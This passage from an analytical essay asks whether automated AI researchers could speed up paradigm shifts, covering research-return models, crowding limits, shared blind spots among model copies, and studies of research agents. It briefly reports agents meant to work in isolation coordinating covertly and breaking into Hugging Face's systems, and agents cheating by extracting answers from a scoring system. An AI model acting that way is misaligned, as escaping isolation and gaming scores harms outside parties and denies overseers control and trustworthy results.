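1. They average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. A tenfold growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9.
4. Software progress alone currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so they use 4.5 months for the first doubling. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, take about 17 months.

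By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this holds if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

The calculation depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) use the same model but cap λ at 1. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ, keeping r at 1.39, the ratio of the averages.

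| λ | β | Doublings of software quality until the pace is tenfold | Growth of the automated workforce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 9 | 512-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | 4,096-fold | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 24 | 17 million-fold | 44 months |

The same r is compatible with a wait of a year and a half or almost four years. In every row, the workforce has to grow enormously while λ stays constant. A laboratory that starts with 2 million automated researchers would have about a billion at the end of the first row and about 34 trillion at the end of the third, and nobody has experience of how well a billion researchers work together.

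The estimates of r have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measure research labor by counting the authors who published in a field, which may leave out people in neighboring fields whose work also mattered. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to people may come from bigger machines. Chan and colleagues think this pushes r upward. Ho and Whitfill's separate estimate from an AI laboratory's data fell below 1 after they accounted for the computing power that experiments need. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which pushes r downward.

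Tadepalli, like Chan and colleagues, doubts that enough weak researchers can stand in for one outstanding one. He therefore separates efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can run, from capability, which determines what share of research tasks they can do. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. He estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency, which adds researchers, was usually the slower of the two to improve.

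All these forecasts use the record of human research to predict what AI systems would do. Cunningham and colleagues do this explicitly by combining human researchers, automated researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and assuming that every kind of effort builds on existing software in the same way. This assumption lets them apply the historical data to AI systems, but the data include no case in which the number of researchers in a field grew a thousandfold within two years.

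### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Trammell accepts that the standard model allows for diminishing returns, but objects that it still lets technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers working at once. With λ = 0.5, making progress a thousand times faster takes a million times as many researchers, and nothing in the model prevents this from working.

His counterexample is a factory that makes robots. Its owner could not double its productivity in ten minutes with any number of today's engineers using today's tools. The engineers have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, adding engineers cannot eliminate the time these rounds take.

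Trammell gives the name parallelization technology to the tools and methods, such as this simulator, that let more research effort be useful at once. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, in which software coordinates many AI agents on one project. He then replaces research effort in the standard model with the scarcer of two things:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input) and (what parallelization technology can absorb)

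If a laboratory has a million automated researchers but its methods of dividing the work can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, it progresses as if it had 10,000. Better methods would speed it up immediately, but more researchers would not. Trammell thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, because these methods improved fast enough to keep up. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers so quickly.

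Trammell distinguishes three possible outcomes, depending on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as effective research input grows, the standard forecast still holds. If it improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not indefinitely.

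A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the difference is. Suppose progress is proportional to effective research input, the supply of automated researchers quadruples each time technology doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. The laboratory starts with exactly as many researchers as its methods allow it to use effectively.

| Each time technology doubles, the number of researchers the laboratory can use | First three doublings (months) | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
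|---|---|---|---|
| quadruples, as fast as the supply | 12, 6, 3 | 23 months | 24 months |
| triples | 12, 8, 5.3 | 31 months | 35 months |
| doubles | 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 10 years |
| stays the same | 12, 24, 48 | 31 years | about 1,000 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's possibilities, and the last shows a laboratory that never learns to use more researchers. The supply is the same in every row. The first two rows differ by less than a year over ten doublings, so a laboratory loses little if its ceiling rises slightly too slowly. The loss is large when the ceiling rises only as fast as technology itself.

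In Trammell's model, the feedback loop still fades if r is below 1, as it does in the standard model. But an r above 1 no longer guarantees that the loop accelerates, so a forecaster also needs to know how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell calls this an empirical question, and he does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion.

Chan and colleagues accept part of the argument. Citing Trammell, they warn that the standard models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor, and they add that economists have checked those models only against growth of a few percent a year. They also concede that the models break down in the limit, where infinite labor would produce infinite progress in finite time. They still keep the 17-month estimate as an illustration of what would happen if there were no other constraints. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's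 co-authors, and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give diminishing returns to parallel labor a parameter separate from r. A penalty of that kind makes each added researcher less useful, whereas a ceiling would make added researchers useless until the methods improve.

Trammell himself lists several good reasons to expect AI systems to suffer less from crowding than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the number of researchers that can work together might make a one-time jump when machines take over. The copies would not leave to found competing companies. A human field that grows quickly also has to recruit less talented people, whereas copies of an AI system are all equally capable.

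A laboratory could also run fewer copies at higher speed. At λ = 0.5, a million researchers achieve as much as one researcher working a thousand times as fast. If the same chips could run 100,000 copies at ten times the speed, those copies would achieve as much as one researcher working about 3,200 times as fast. The stronger the penalty for crowding, the more a laboratory gains by running fewer, faster copies. This only works where research is slowed by thinking rather than by waiting for experiments.

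### The time for one trip around the loop

Ord instead derives a limit from the time an improvement in AI takes to feed back into the research that produces the next one. He calls this the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a better system before that system can help with the next, whereas the standard model treats improvement as continuous, with gains compounding at every instant.

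An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows why this matters. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years and that AI systems then do the research for further doublings. They run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, for example because a new chip takes that long to make. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed grows exponentially at a steady rate, though an extremely quick one, of 16 times per year.

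Ord proves more generally that progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite period. A fixed minimum generation time rules this out, however much each trip contributes. He thinks a minimum is very likely. Agents can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of the process and would soon stop yielding gains if nothing else changed. Better pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades.

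The floor also casts doubt on the 17-month calculation. Its ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months. If improvements had to wait for such a run, each run would have to bring a 64-fold gain to keep up. Chan and colleagues mention ways around this, such as repeatedly improving an existing model without training a new one, but say that nobody knows how far these can go.

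Testing a candidate paradigm takes at least as long as a laboratory needs to build whatever the test requires. More researchers reduce this minimum time only if they find a way to shorten the building step.

### Large scientific fields

The growth of science gives some evidence on what happens when many more people work on a subject. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 across 241 subjects, and 1.8 billion citations among them. They compared fields at different sizes, measured by papers published per year, and looked at how the most-cited works changed.

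In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join them. Citations also became more concentrated. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Over the same growth, the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

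Chu and Evans attribute the pattern to overload. Readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known works, and authors have to connect their own work to those to get it published and read. So many new ideas also arrive that none can gain attention gradually. If this explanation is right, adding researchers could make a successor to the prevailing approach easier to discover but harder for the field to notice.

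The data cannot establish that field size is the cause. Fields tend to grow as they get older, and an old field may have stable classics because it has already answered its main questions. Citations also measure attention, which can stay on a few famous papers while knowledge advances elsewhere. Overload might affect automated researchers less, since an AI system can read far more papers than a person. The people who decide which results deserve funding would still be just as overloaded, unless they also leave the sorting to AI systems.

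### Testing where added agents stop helping

The history of science does not show how many researchers can usefully work at once, because science has grown gradually while many other things changed. AI agents make a proper experiment possible, because a laboratory can start a thousand of them on a problem as easily as ten. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that researchers had barely studied the question. He proposed giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The results could show at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

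Over a long project, progress slows both because agents get in each other's way and because the easy ideas run out. The experiment needs a fixed period to separate these effects. It would also clearly distinguish the two models. Under the standard model, each doubling of the number of agents raises progress by the same percentage, whatever the group's size. If going from 100 agents to 200 raises it by 60%, so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. Under Trammell's model, the gain falls to zero once the group has more agents than its methods can put to use.

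In the accompanying paper, Trammell also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT to see whether each works without the others. If so, many people could have found them at the same time, but if an improvement helps only after earlier ones are in place, they probably had to come in order.

Existing systems show that large numbers of agents can run at once, but not that they can all do useful research. Sun and colleagues report that over three months their system carried out thousands of rounds of research and checking in more than ten scientific fields, with nobody writing code by hand. They designed it to add parallel projects without new instructions, but their account of that design doesn't compare progress at different numbers of agents. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke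 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues cite this as a warning about control. It also suggests that groups of this size can organize themselves, though success at hacking is much easier to recognize than success at research.

A test on NanoGPT would measure crowding among researchers refining one design. To learn about paradigm transitions, experimenters would also need problems with several unrelated routes to a solution, and would have to compare agents spread across the routes with the same number all working on one route.

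### Rival approaches and parts of one project

The parts of a single project have to fit together. A change to a model's architecture may require different training data, so the team working on the data needs to know about it. Teams working on rival approaches can ignore most of what the others do until it is time to compare results. In the invented example above, a team of 100 did the work of one person because its members spent so much time keeping up with colleagues. Split into ten separate teams of ten, they would do the work of 91.

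Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, describes a similar contrast in computing. Extra processors may do little to finish a given job sooner, but they can complete a much larger job in the same time. Searching a hundred approaches is one such larger job.

Trammell's ceiling therefore applies to each approach separately. Suppose that any one approach can absorb 1,000 researchers. A laboratory with a million researchers could use only 0.1% of them to refine the existing approach, or 10% if it also pursued 99 rivals. To use them all, it would need a thousand distinct approaches, and copies of one AI system may not think of that many. Once the available approaches were fully staffed, additional researchers would repeat each other's work. The supply of distinct ideas would then limit how many researchers the laboratory could use, as tools and methods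 do within a single project.

Dividing researchers among separate approaches does not shorten the serial steps within each one. Each approach still has to go through its own rounds of trial and correction, just as extra prototypes in Nelson's aircraft example never brought the total time below 40 months.

Isolated teams also learn less from each other. The Manhattan Project could develop the centrifuge and the diffusion plant separately, but its planners had to compare them repeatedly to decide where to spend more. *Academia x Industry* recommends that researchers stay open to combining competing solutions, because parallel efforts on one problem are unlikely to use exactly the same techniques. Someone then has to know all the solutions well enough to see what could be combined, which requires some of the communication that separation avoided.

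Choosing between approaches is the hardest part of research to divide. Sun and colleagues found that when many projects run at once, the main problem is deciding which to advance, which to criticize and which to stop. In their system, AI agents coordinate the projects, but people judge which results matter. If people keep that task, the number of people available can limit the whole search.

Tadepalli's model gives a formula for such a limit. If AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, total research capacity can never exceed:

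(number of human researchers) × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI systems can do half of the tasks, capacity is at most about six times what the human staff could do alone, however many automated researchers the laboratory runs. If they can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit much more than adding researchers does. Choosing a research direction is likely to be one of those last tasks.

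Pursuing separate approaches lets a laboratory use more researchers only until it commits to one of them. In the example where each approach can use at most 1,000 researchers, a search across a hundred approaches can occupy 100,000 people or agents, but developing the winner can occupy only 1,000. After committing, a laboratory with a million automated researchers would finish no sooner than one with a thousand, unless its methods had improved.

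## Whether automated researchers look beyond the prevailing paradigm

A large search needs distinct approaches, and once AI systems do most of the searching, they also have to come up with most of those approaches. Copies of one model might propose thousands of designs that differ in detail but stay close to the prevailing paradigm. Such a search would quickly produce many refinements but could miss the paradigm's successor.

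### What copies of one model have in common

Copies of a model know the same things, which Trammell counts as an advantage when they work together on one project. But for the same reason, if one copy overlooks an idea when searching for rival approaches, the others probably will too.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, makes a similar argument about mistakes. Human laboratories differ in their equipment, training and institutions, so their errors are largely unrelated and one group can catch another's. If copies of one model propose a hypothesis, design the experiment and check the result, every step rests on the same assumptions. The next model can also pick up a mistake if developers train it on the published results.

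This shared knowledge probably leans toward the prevailing paradigm, because language models learn largely from published work. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that the published record already reflects a narrow search. He compares science to gradient descent, which improves a neural network through small steps and can stop at a point where every small step makes things worse, even though a much better point lies further away. He argues that science gets stuck in the same way because reviewers learned the existing methods, students spend years mastering them, and funders prefer proposals that can show early results.

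One of his examples is the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who in 1894 proposed a theory of how wings produce lift. The mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider and partly because they preferred exact solutions to workable approximations. A language model trained on the Cambridge literature of the time would have learned about the idea mainly as an error. Mabrok's wider thesis is hard to test, since nobody knows what the best possible theory of anything would look like.

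Copies of a research agent also share a measure of success, usually a score that engineers give them to raise. A company that earns its money from the incumbent paradigm has a reason to choose a score that favors it. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research done jointly by people and AI agents, notes that someone searching for a new paradigm may have no settled goals or standards of proof. Most tests of research agents measure how well they finish a bounded task, which is closer to solving puzzles within a paradigm than to searching for a new one.

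There is also reason to expect AI systems to search more widely than people. Jeannot notes that language models have read work from every discipline, whereas a scientist knows one or two. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. According to Jeannot, it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

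### The shared-blind-spot formula

The chance that at least one of n independent approaches works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To allow for shared blind spots, let c be the chance that the successor lies somewhere none of the copies will look, however many of them search. If it doesn't, each copy finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Therefore:

chance that at least one copy finds it = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

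With c = 40%, p = 5% and n = 100, the result is 60%, compared with 99.4% without a blind spot. With the blind spot, increasing n cannot raise the result above 60%.

| Copies | No blind spot | c = 20% | c = 40% | Two models, c = 40% each, blind spots independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 80% | 60% | 84% |

The last column shows the results when the copies are split equally between two models. With ten copies, splitting them makes almost no difference, because the search is too small for the blind spot to matter much. With a hundred copies, splitting them raises the chance of finding the successor by 20 percentage points, while using a thousand copies of one model instead raises it by less than half a point. The gain from splitting shrinks if the two models overlook the same things. If both miss the successor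 in 30% of cases, the chance of finding it can't exceed 70%.

A laboratory could easily underestimate this problem. In a single copy's record, it would see an overall success rate of 3% (60% of 5%). If it assumed that copies succeed or fail independently, it would expect at least one of a hundred copies to succeed 95% of the time.

Repeated failure is evidence that a laboratory's copies cannot see the successor paradigm. Suppose the laboratory knows that a successor exists and initially thinks there is a 40% chance that its copies cannot see it. That probability should rise to 53% after ten failures and 99% after a hundred. Adding more copies is then nearly pointless, but a different kind of searcher might still succeed. In the earlier example where every approach needed a material that might not exist, no searcher could have helped.

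The 40% figure is invented. Measurements of how similar AI-generated ideas are to one another give some indication of whether the real c is large.

### 219,655 research ideas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, sorted scientific papers into 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. In each run, an AI system received five related papers from one area and had to propose a research idea consisting of a question and a method. They tested five agent frameworks, which are programs that organize a model's work. One asked the model for an idea. The others had agents revise their own proposals, plan in stages, discuss in assigned roles or enter hypotheses in a tournament. Each framework ran with five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

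All the frameworks called for novelty, and Agent Laboratory called for ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". All but the simplest could also search a database for more papers, but only those that existed when the starting papers came out.

Tang and Yang compared ideas using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The distance between two lists is zero when they point the same way and grows as they diverge.

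| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's leading topics in the next year that the ideas covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, estimated from the most similar human papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The first row compares the spread of the AI ideas with that of a sample of the starting papers. The other rows compare the AI ideas with later papers that cite at least one starting paper. The AI ideas were more tightly bunched than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Even in mathematics, they stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did.

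More elaborate frameworks helped only in part. The simplest one produced ideas closest to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.265, and Agent Laboratory produced the most distant, at 0.382. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also slightly closer to one another than those of any other framework, with a spread of 0.541. GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models that the public cannot download, had the narrowest spread (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers), although its ideas resembled human work that was cited about as often as the later papers.

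The comparison has several weaknesses. Four of the five models are small, and all five are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. An agent that starts from five papers will naturally write something close to them, whereas someone writing a later paper may have read hundreds and may cite one of the five only in passing. Texts written by language models can also sound alike even when the plans behind them differ.

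The measures are also imperfect guides to paradigms. The next year's leading topics are those most researchers went on to study, and a successor to the prevailing approach usually starts out unpopular, so an agent that proposed one would score badly. Rival paradigms can also look similar as text, because they address the same problem in much the same words.

Tang and Yang found that only 10.5% of the AI ideas involved a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% brought in a new method. The shortage of new questions matters less than a shortage of new methods would, because a successor typically answers an old question with a new method, as the liquid-crystal display did when it replaced the cathode-ray tube. However, Tang and Yang counted a method as new if the five starting papers lacked it, so the 90.4% includes techniques that are standard elsewhere.

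A spread 7.5% below the human level is a modest narrowing, and we can't convert it into a value for c. We can also infer little from an average about the rare, distant ideas that might include a successor. The distribution of distances is more worrying, because later human papers ranged much further from the starting papers than the AI ideas did. If successors lie far out, more of the human papers were in the right region.

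### A thousand experiments on linear attention

Tang and Yang's agents only proposed ideas. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that also tests its ideas. It designs neural networks, trains them and uses the results to design the next ones, without human help during the search.

ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, the attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention replaces this with a calculation that grows only in proportion to the length. One part of ASI-Arch starts from one of the ten best designs so far, proposes a new design and writes the code. It draws on lessons from earlier experiments and on about 150 notes that Xu and colleagues prepared from some 100 papers on linear attention. Other parts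 train the network, fix errors and record why the design did well or badly.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on small models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet, the human-made linear-attention network used as the baseline. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these on models 17 times as large, and 105 beat the best existing designs under the same conditions. They then trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average across 14 accuracy tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human-made rival, scored 0.34 points higher. Within this area of design, the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments.

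All 105 designs were versions of linear attention. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each design's ideas came from. About 52% came from the notes on human papers, 38% from the system's own earlier experiments and 10% from neither, which they labeled originality. Among the best 105 designs, originality accounted for only 6.6%. The best designs also relied on a few familiar components and seldom used exotic ones such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. Xu and colleagues consider this the right behavior in such a specialized field, and it probably is when the goal is to refine an existing approach.

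The search rules would also have made a successor hard to recognize. ASI-Arch threw out any design whose training error fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a gain that large usually means the network has seen the answers. It stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed. A third of each design's score came from a language model, which rated qualities such as elegance and novelty from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet set at 5 and an improved DeltaNet at 10. These rules save a lot of computing power when the goal is a better DeltaNet, but a new paradigm might run slowly on code written for the old one, or be so much better that its results looked like a mistake.

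Xu and colleagues say they removed the fixed menu of options that limited earlier automated design, and the system could write any code. But people chose the field, the baseline and the notes. Nobody asked ASI-Arch to leave the paradigm, so it doesn't show that AI systems are unable to. Later projects set similar boundaries. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) again searches for linear-attention designs, starting from about 150 notes on 100 papers. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 AI researchers that all run on GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model. They may change only the part of the network that stores and retrieves earlier text.

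Linear attention is a possible replacement for ordinary attention, so such systems could speed up a transition by improving a rival that people have already found. However, what they learn from one family of networks may not help much with others. Xu and colleagues drew general rules from patterns in the 105 designs and applied them to three other families of linear-cost networks. The family most similar to DeltaNet gained 2.05 points. The other two gained 0.35 and 0.14, perhaps partly because designers had already improved them heavily.

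### A processor based on a 1990 idea

In November 2026 Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, presented a processor design called Frostbite. The company's AI agents chose the basic concept after reading papers and building rough models. The company says it gave the agents no assumptions about how a processor should work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. But Architect Labs' staff chose the programs that the processor had to run well.

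A conventional processor works out which instructions depend on each other while it runs them. Frostbite uses interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990 in which a program is a network of nodes and the computer runs it by rewriting pairs of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order or all at once. The company's example is the puzzle of placing five queens on a small chessboard so that none can attack another. As an interaction net, the search consists of 3,183 small operations, and the longest chain that has to run in sequence is 262 steps. On average, about 12 operations can therefore run at the same time.

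Architect Labs reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a similarly sized conventional core, averaged over 25 programs. The average is 6.02 on the 10 programs that the agents used to tune the design and 3.83 on the other 15. Results for individual programs range from 1.15 to 23.12. All of them come from simulation, since nobody has manufactured the chip, and the company says that for legal reasons it cannot name the comparison core. That core executes instructions in their original order, whereas faster processors rearrange them, and the company has yet to compare Frostbite with one of those.

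Even if the performance figures turn out to be too high, the agents' choice of concept is evidence about how they search. Given broad freedom, they abandoned the prevailing way of organizing a processor for an idea published 36 years earlier, whereas ASI-Arch never moved beyond linear attention. The ingredients for the maser also lay unused for decades, and a system trained on the whole literature might be good at finding others like them.

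People had not forgotten interaction nets, though. Tendrils Compute, a company in Cambridge, England, raised money in the same month for a processor with thousands of cores working in parallel, and it is developing Vine, the language Frostbite's programs are written in. The agents may therefore have saved little time compared with leaving the work to human engineers. Frostbite is also a single announced success, so it doesn't show whether fifty copies of the same agents would choose fifty different concepts or all choose interaction nets.

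### Open-ended research questions

Researchers looking for a successor to the prevailing paradigm have to decide what to try and when to give up, with no automatic score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these decisions with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results as if reviewing for a conference.

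They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, from debugging rented machines to running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' first ideas. They went wrong afterwards, when each agent tested its most ambitious hypothesis first, on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and dropped it after a disappointing result. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed course after that.

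This habit would be especially harmful in a search for a new paradigm, because an early version of a successor tends to perform worse than the incumbent and does worst in a small, hasty test. If every copy runs the same kind of test, a hundred copies can each discover the successor and discard it, and the result would look the same as if none of them had thought of it.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers and received plenty of criticism. One reviewer, a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Many of its objections matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

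Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different framework, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test some of the stronger models that developers have released since then.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents handled evidence in more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight scientific areas, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra or working out the layout of a hidden circuit. Agents ignored a piece of evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs, and revised a belief after a result contradicted it in only 26%. Kuhn thought that paradigms fall when results that don't fit them accumulate,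 so an agent that ignores such results would be poor at noticing when to leave a paradigm. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model, all old by late 2026, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the reasoning steps.

### Models trained on old texts

Jeannot suggests testing whether an AI system can reach a new paradigm by giving it all the scientific data available up to 1905, the year Albert Einstein published special relativity, and seeing whether it discovers the theory. He doubts that current systems would succeed, because he thinks language models recombine what they have read, whereas relativity required physicists to abandon their ideas about space and time. The Erdős result doesn't settle whether AI systems can reach a new paradigm, since that model applied existing tools to an existing question.

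This is a thought experiment that would be difficult to run. Today's models have all been trained on texts about relativity, so the test needs a model trained only on old texts. Tang and Yang faced a milder version of this problem. They stopped their agents from looking up later papers, but the models' training data may have included some of those papers. People before 1905 also published far less text than modern models are trained on, so a model trained only on that text would be weaker in general, and we might learn little about paradigms from its failure. The prompt writer could also give the answer away by asking whether time passes equally for everyone.

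Success would also need careful interpretation, because the physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already published much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, and several people may have been able to develop the theory. A theory developed long after the ideas it depends on would be a harder test.

A set of such tests could estimate c. Suppose researchers picked ten past transitions, trained a model on the texts available before each one, and ran hundreds of copies on the problem. If every copy missed the successor in four of the ten cases, the estimate of c would be 40%. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. Some of the four successors might be very hard to find rather than invisible, which the researchers could check by running many more copies on those cases.

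### Widening the search

Asking agents to be more adventurous has had little effect. All of Tang and Yang's frameworks included such instructions, but the ideas stayed narrow. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for at least 48 hours before starting to write, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

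Developers can also prevent repeats. ASI-Arch compares each proposal with the most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. The GPT-6 Astra researchers propose ideas one at a time, which adds a serial step, though up to eight of them can otherwise work in parallel. Avoiding repeats raises the useful n in the formula but doesn't change c, because a thousand different proposals can all miss the same region.

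The clearest evidence for a remedy comes from assigning agents different starting directions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents, each with its own direction, reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

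Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues sorted every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is 0 when all nine agents work on one family and about 3.2 bits when each works on a different one. Entropy fell quickly for the undirected team and stayed higher for the directed one, which also improved faster and finished with a better score. When the researchers asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool also leaned heavily toward self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced this bias but did not remove it.

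Wen and colleagues saw several of the assigned directions succeed that they had expected to fail, and they suggest that a search may need diversity more than research taste, at least where the outcome can be scored. This supports spreading copies across approaches, but the study compared only one directed team with one undirected team. The agents also found ways to cheat, including extracting correct answers from the scoring system, so a high score was not always a real advance. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a much larger production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

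Assigning directions to agents helps with a paradigm transition only if the list includes the right direction, and whoever writes the list can have blind spots too. If the same model writes it, c hardly changes. People could write it, but then the search would depend on the few humans who still choose directions. A vague hint from each of them could still keep thousands of agents busy.

Using different models is another way to lower c. As a rough check, Tang and Yang's data give an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different language models, which closes about a third of the gap between the AI average of 0.554 and the human average of 0.599. The distance between ideas from different frameworks was almost the same, 0.572. Mixing models therefore helps, but they are far from independent, and the 84% limit for two models in the earlier table is too optimistic. Ríos-García and colleagues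 also found that their three models differed in ability but followed similar patterns of reasoning. Both studies used general-purpose models built by companies. A laboratory that deliberately trained its models on different bodies of text might get more variety, though it would have to train several models.

A laboratory could also send agents to look for anomalies or neglected ideas. Mabrok recommends returning to the points where a field chose one framework over another, and the search could include approaches that people dropped for lack of time, as the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge. Frostbite is an encouraging example of searching for neglected ideas, though it had no comparison group. The evidence on anomalies is less favorable. Agents ignored some of their own evidence in about two thirds of runs, so they would have to become much better at taking evidence into account before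 anyone could rely on them to find the important anomalies.

Each of these remedies produces more unusual candidates that someone has to test. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that as new ideas become very easy to produce, the means of checking them will be scarce, and that keeping projects diverse will take deliberate coordination. Cheap tests led the agents of Kirgis and colleagues to give up their most ambitious hypotheses. To keep pursuing such hypotheses, a laboratory has to pay for larger tests, most of which will fail.

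## Computing power and full-scale tests in AI research

A new way of building AI is the most favorable case for a fast paradigm transition, because it needs no new factory. In the hypothetical software example, testing took one of the 1.7 years that remained after search became ten times faster. The benefit of more researchers therefore depends largely on how much they can shorten testing.

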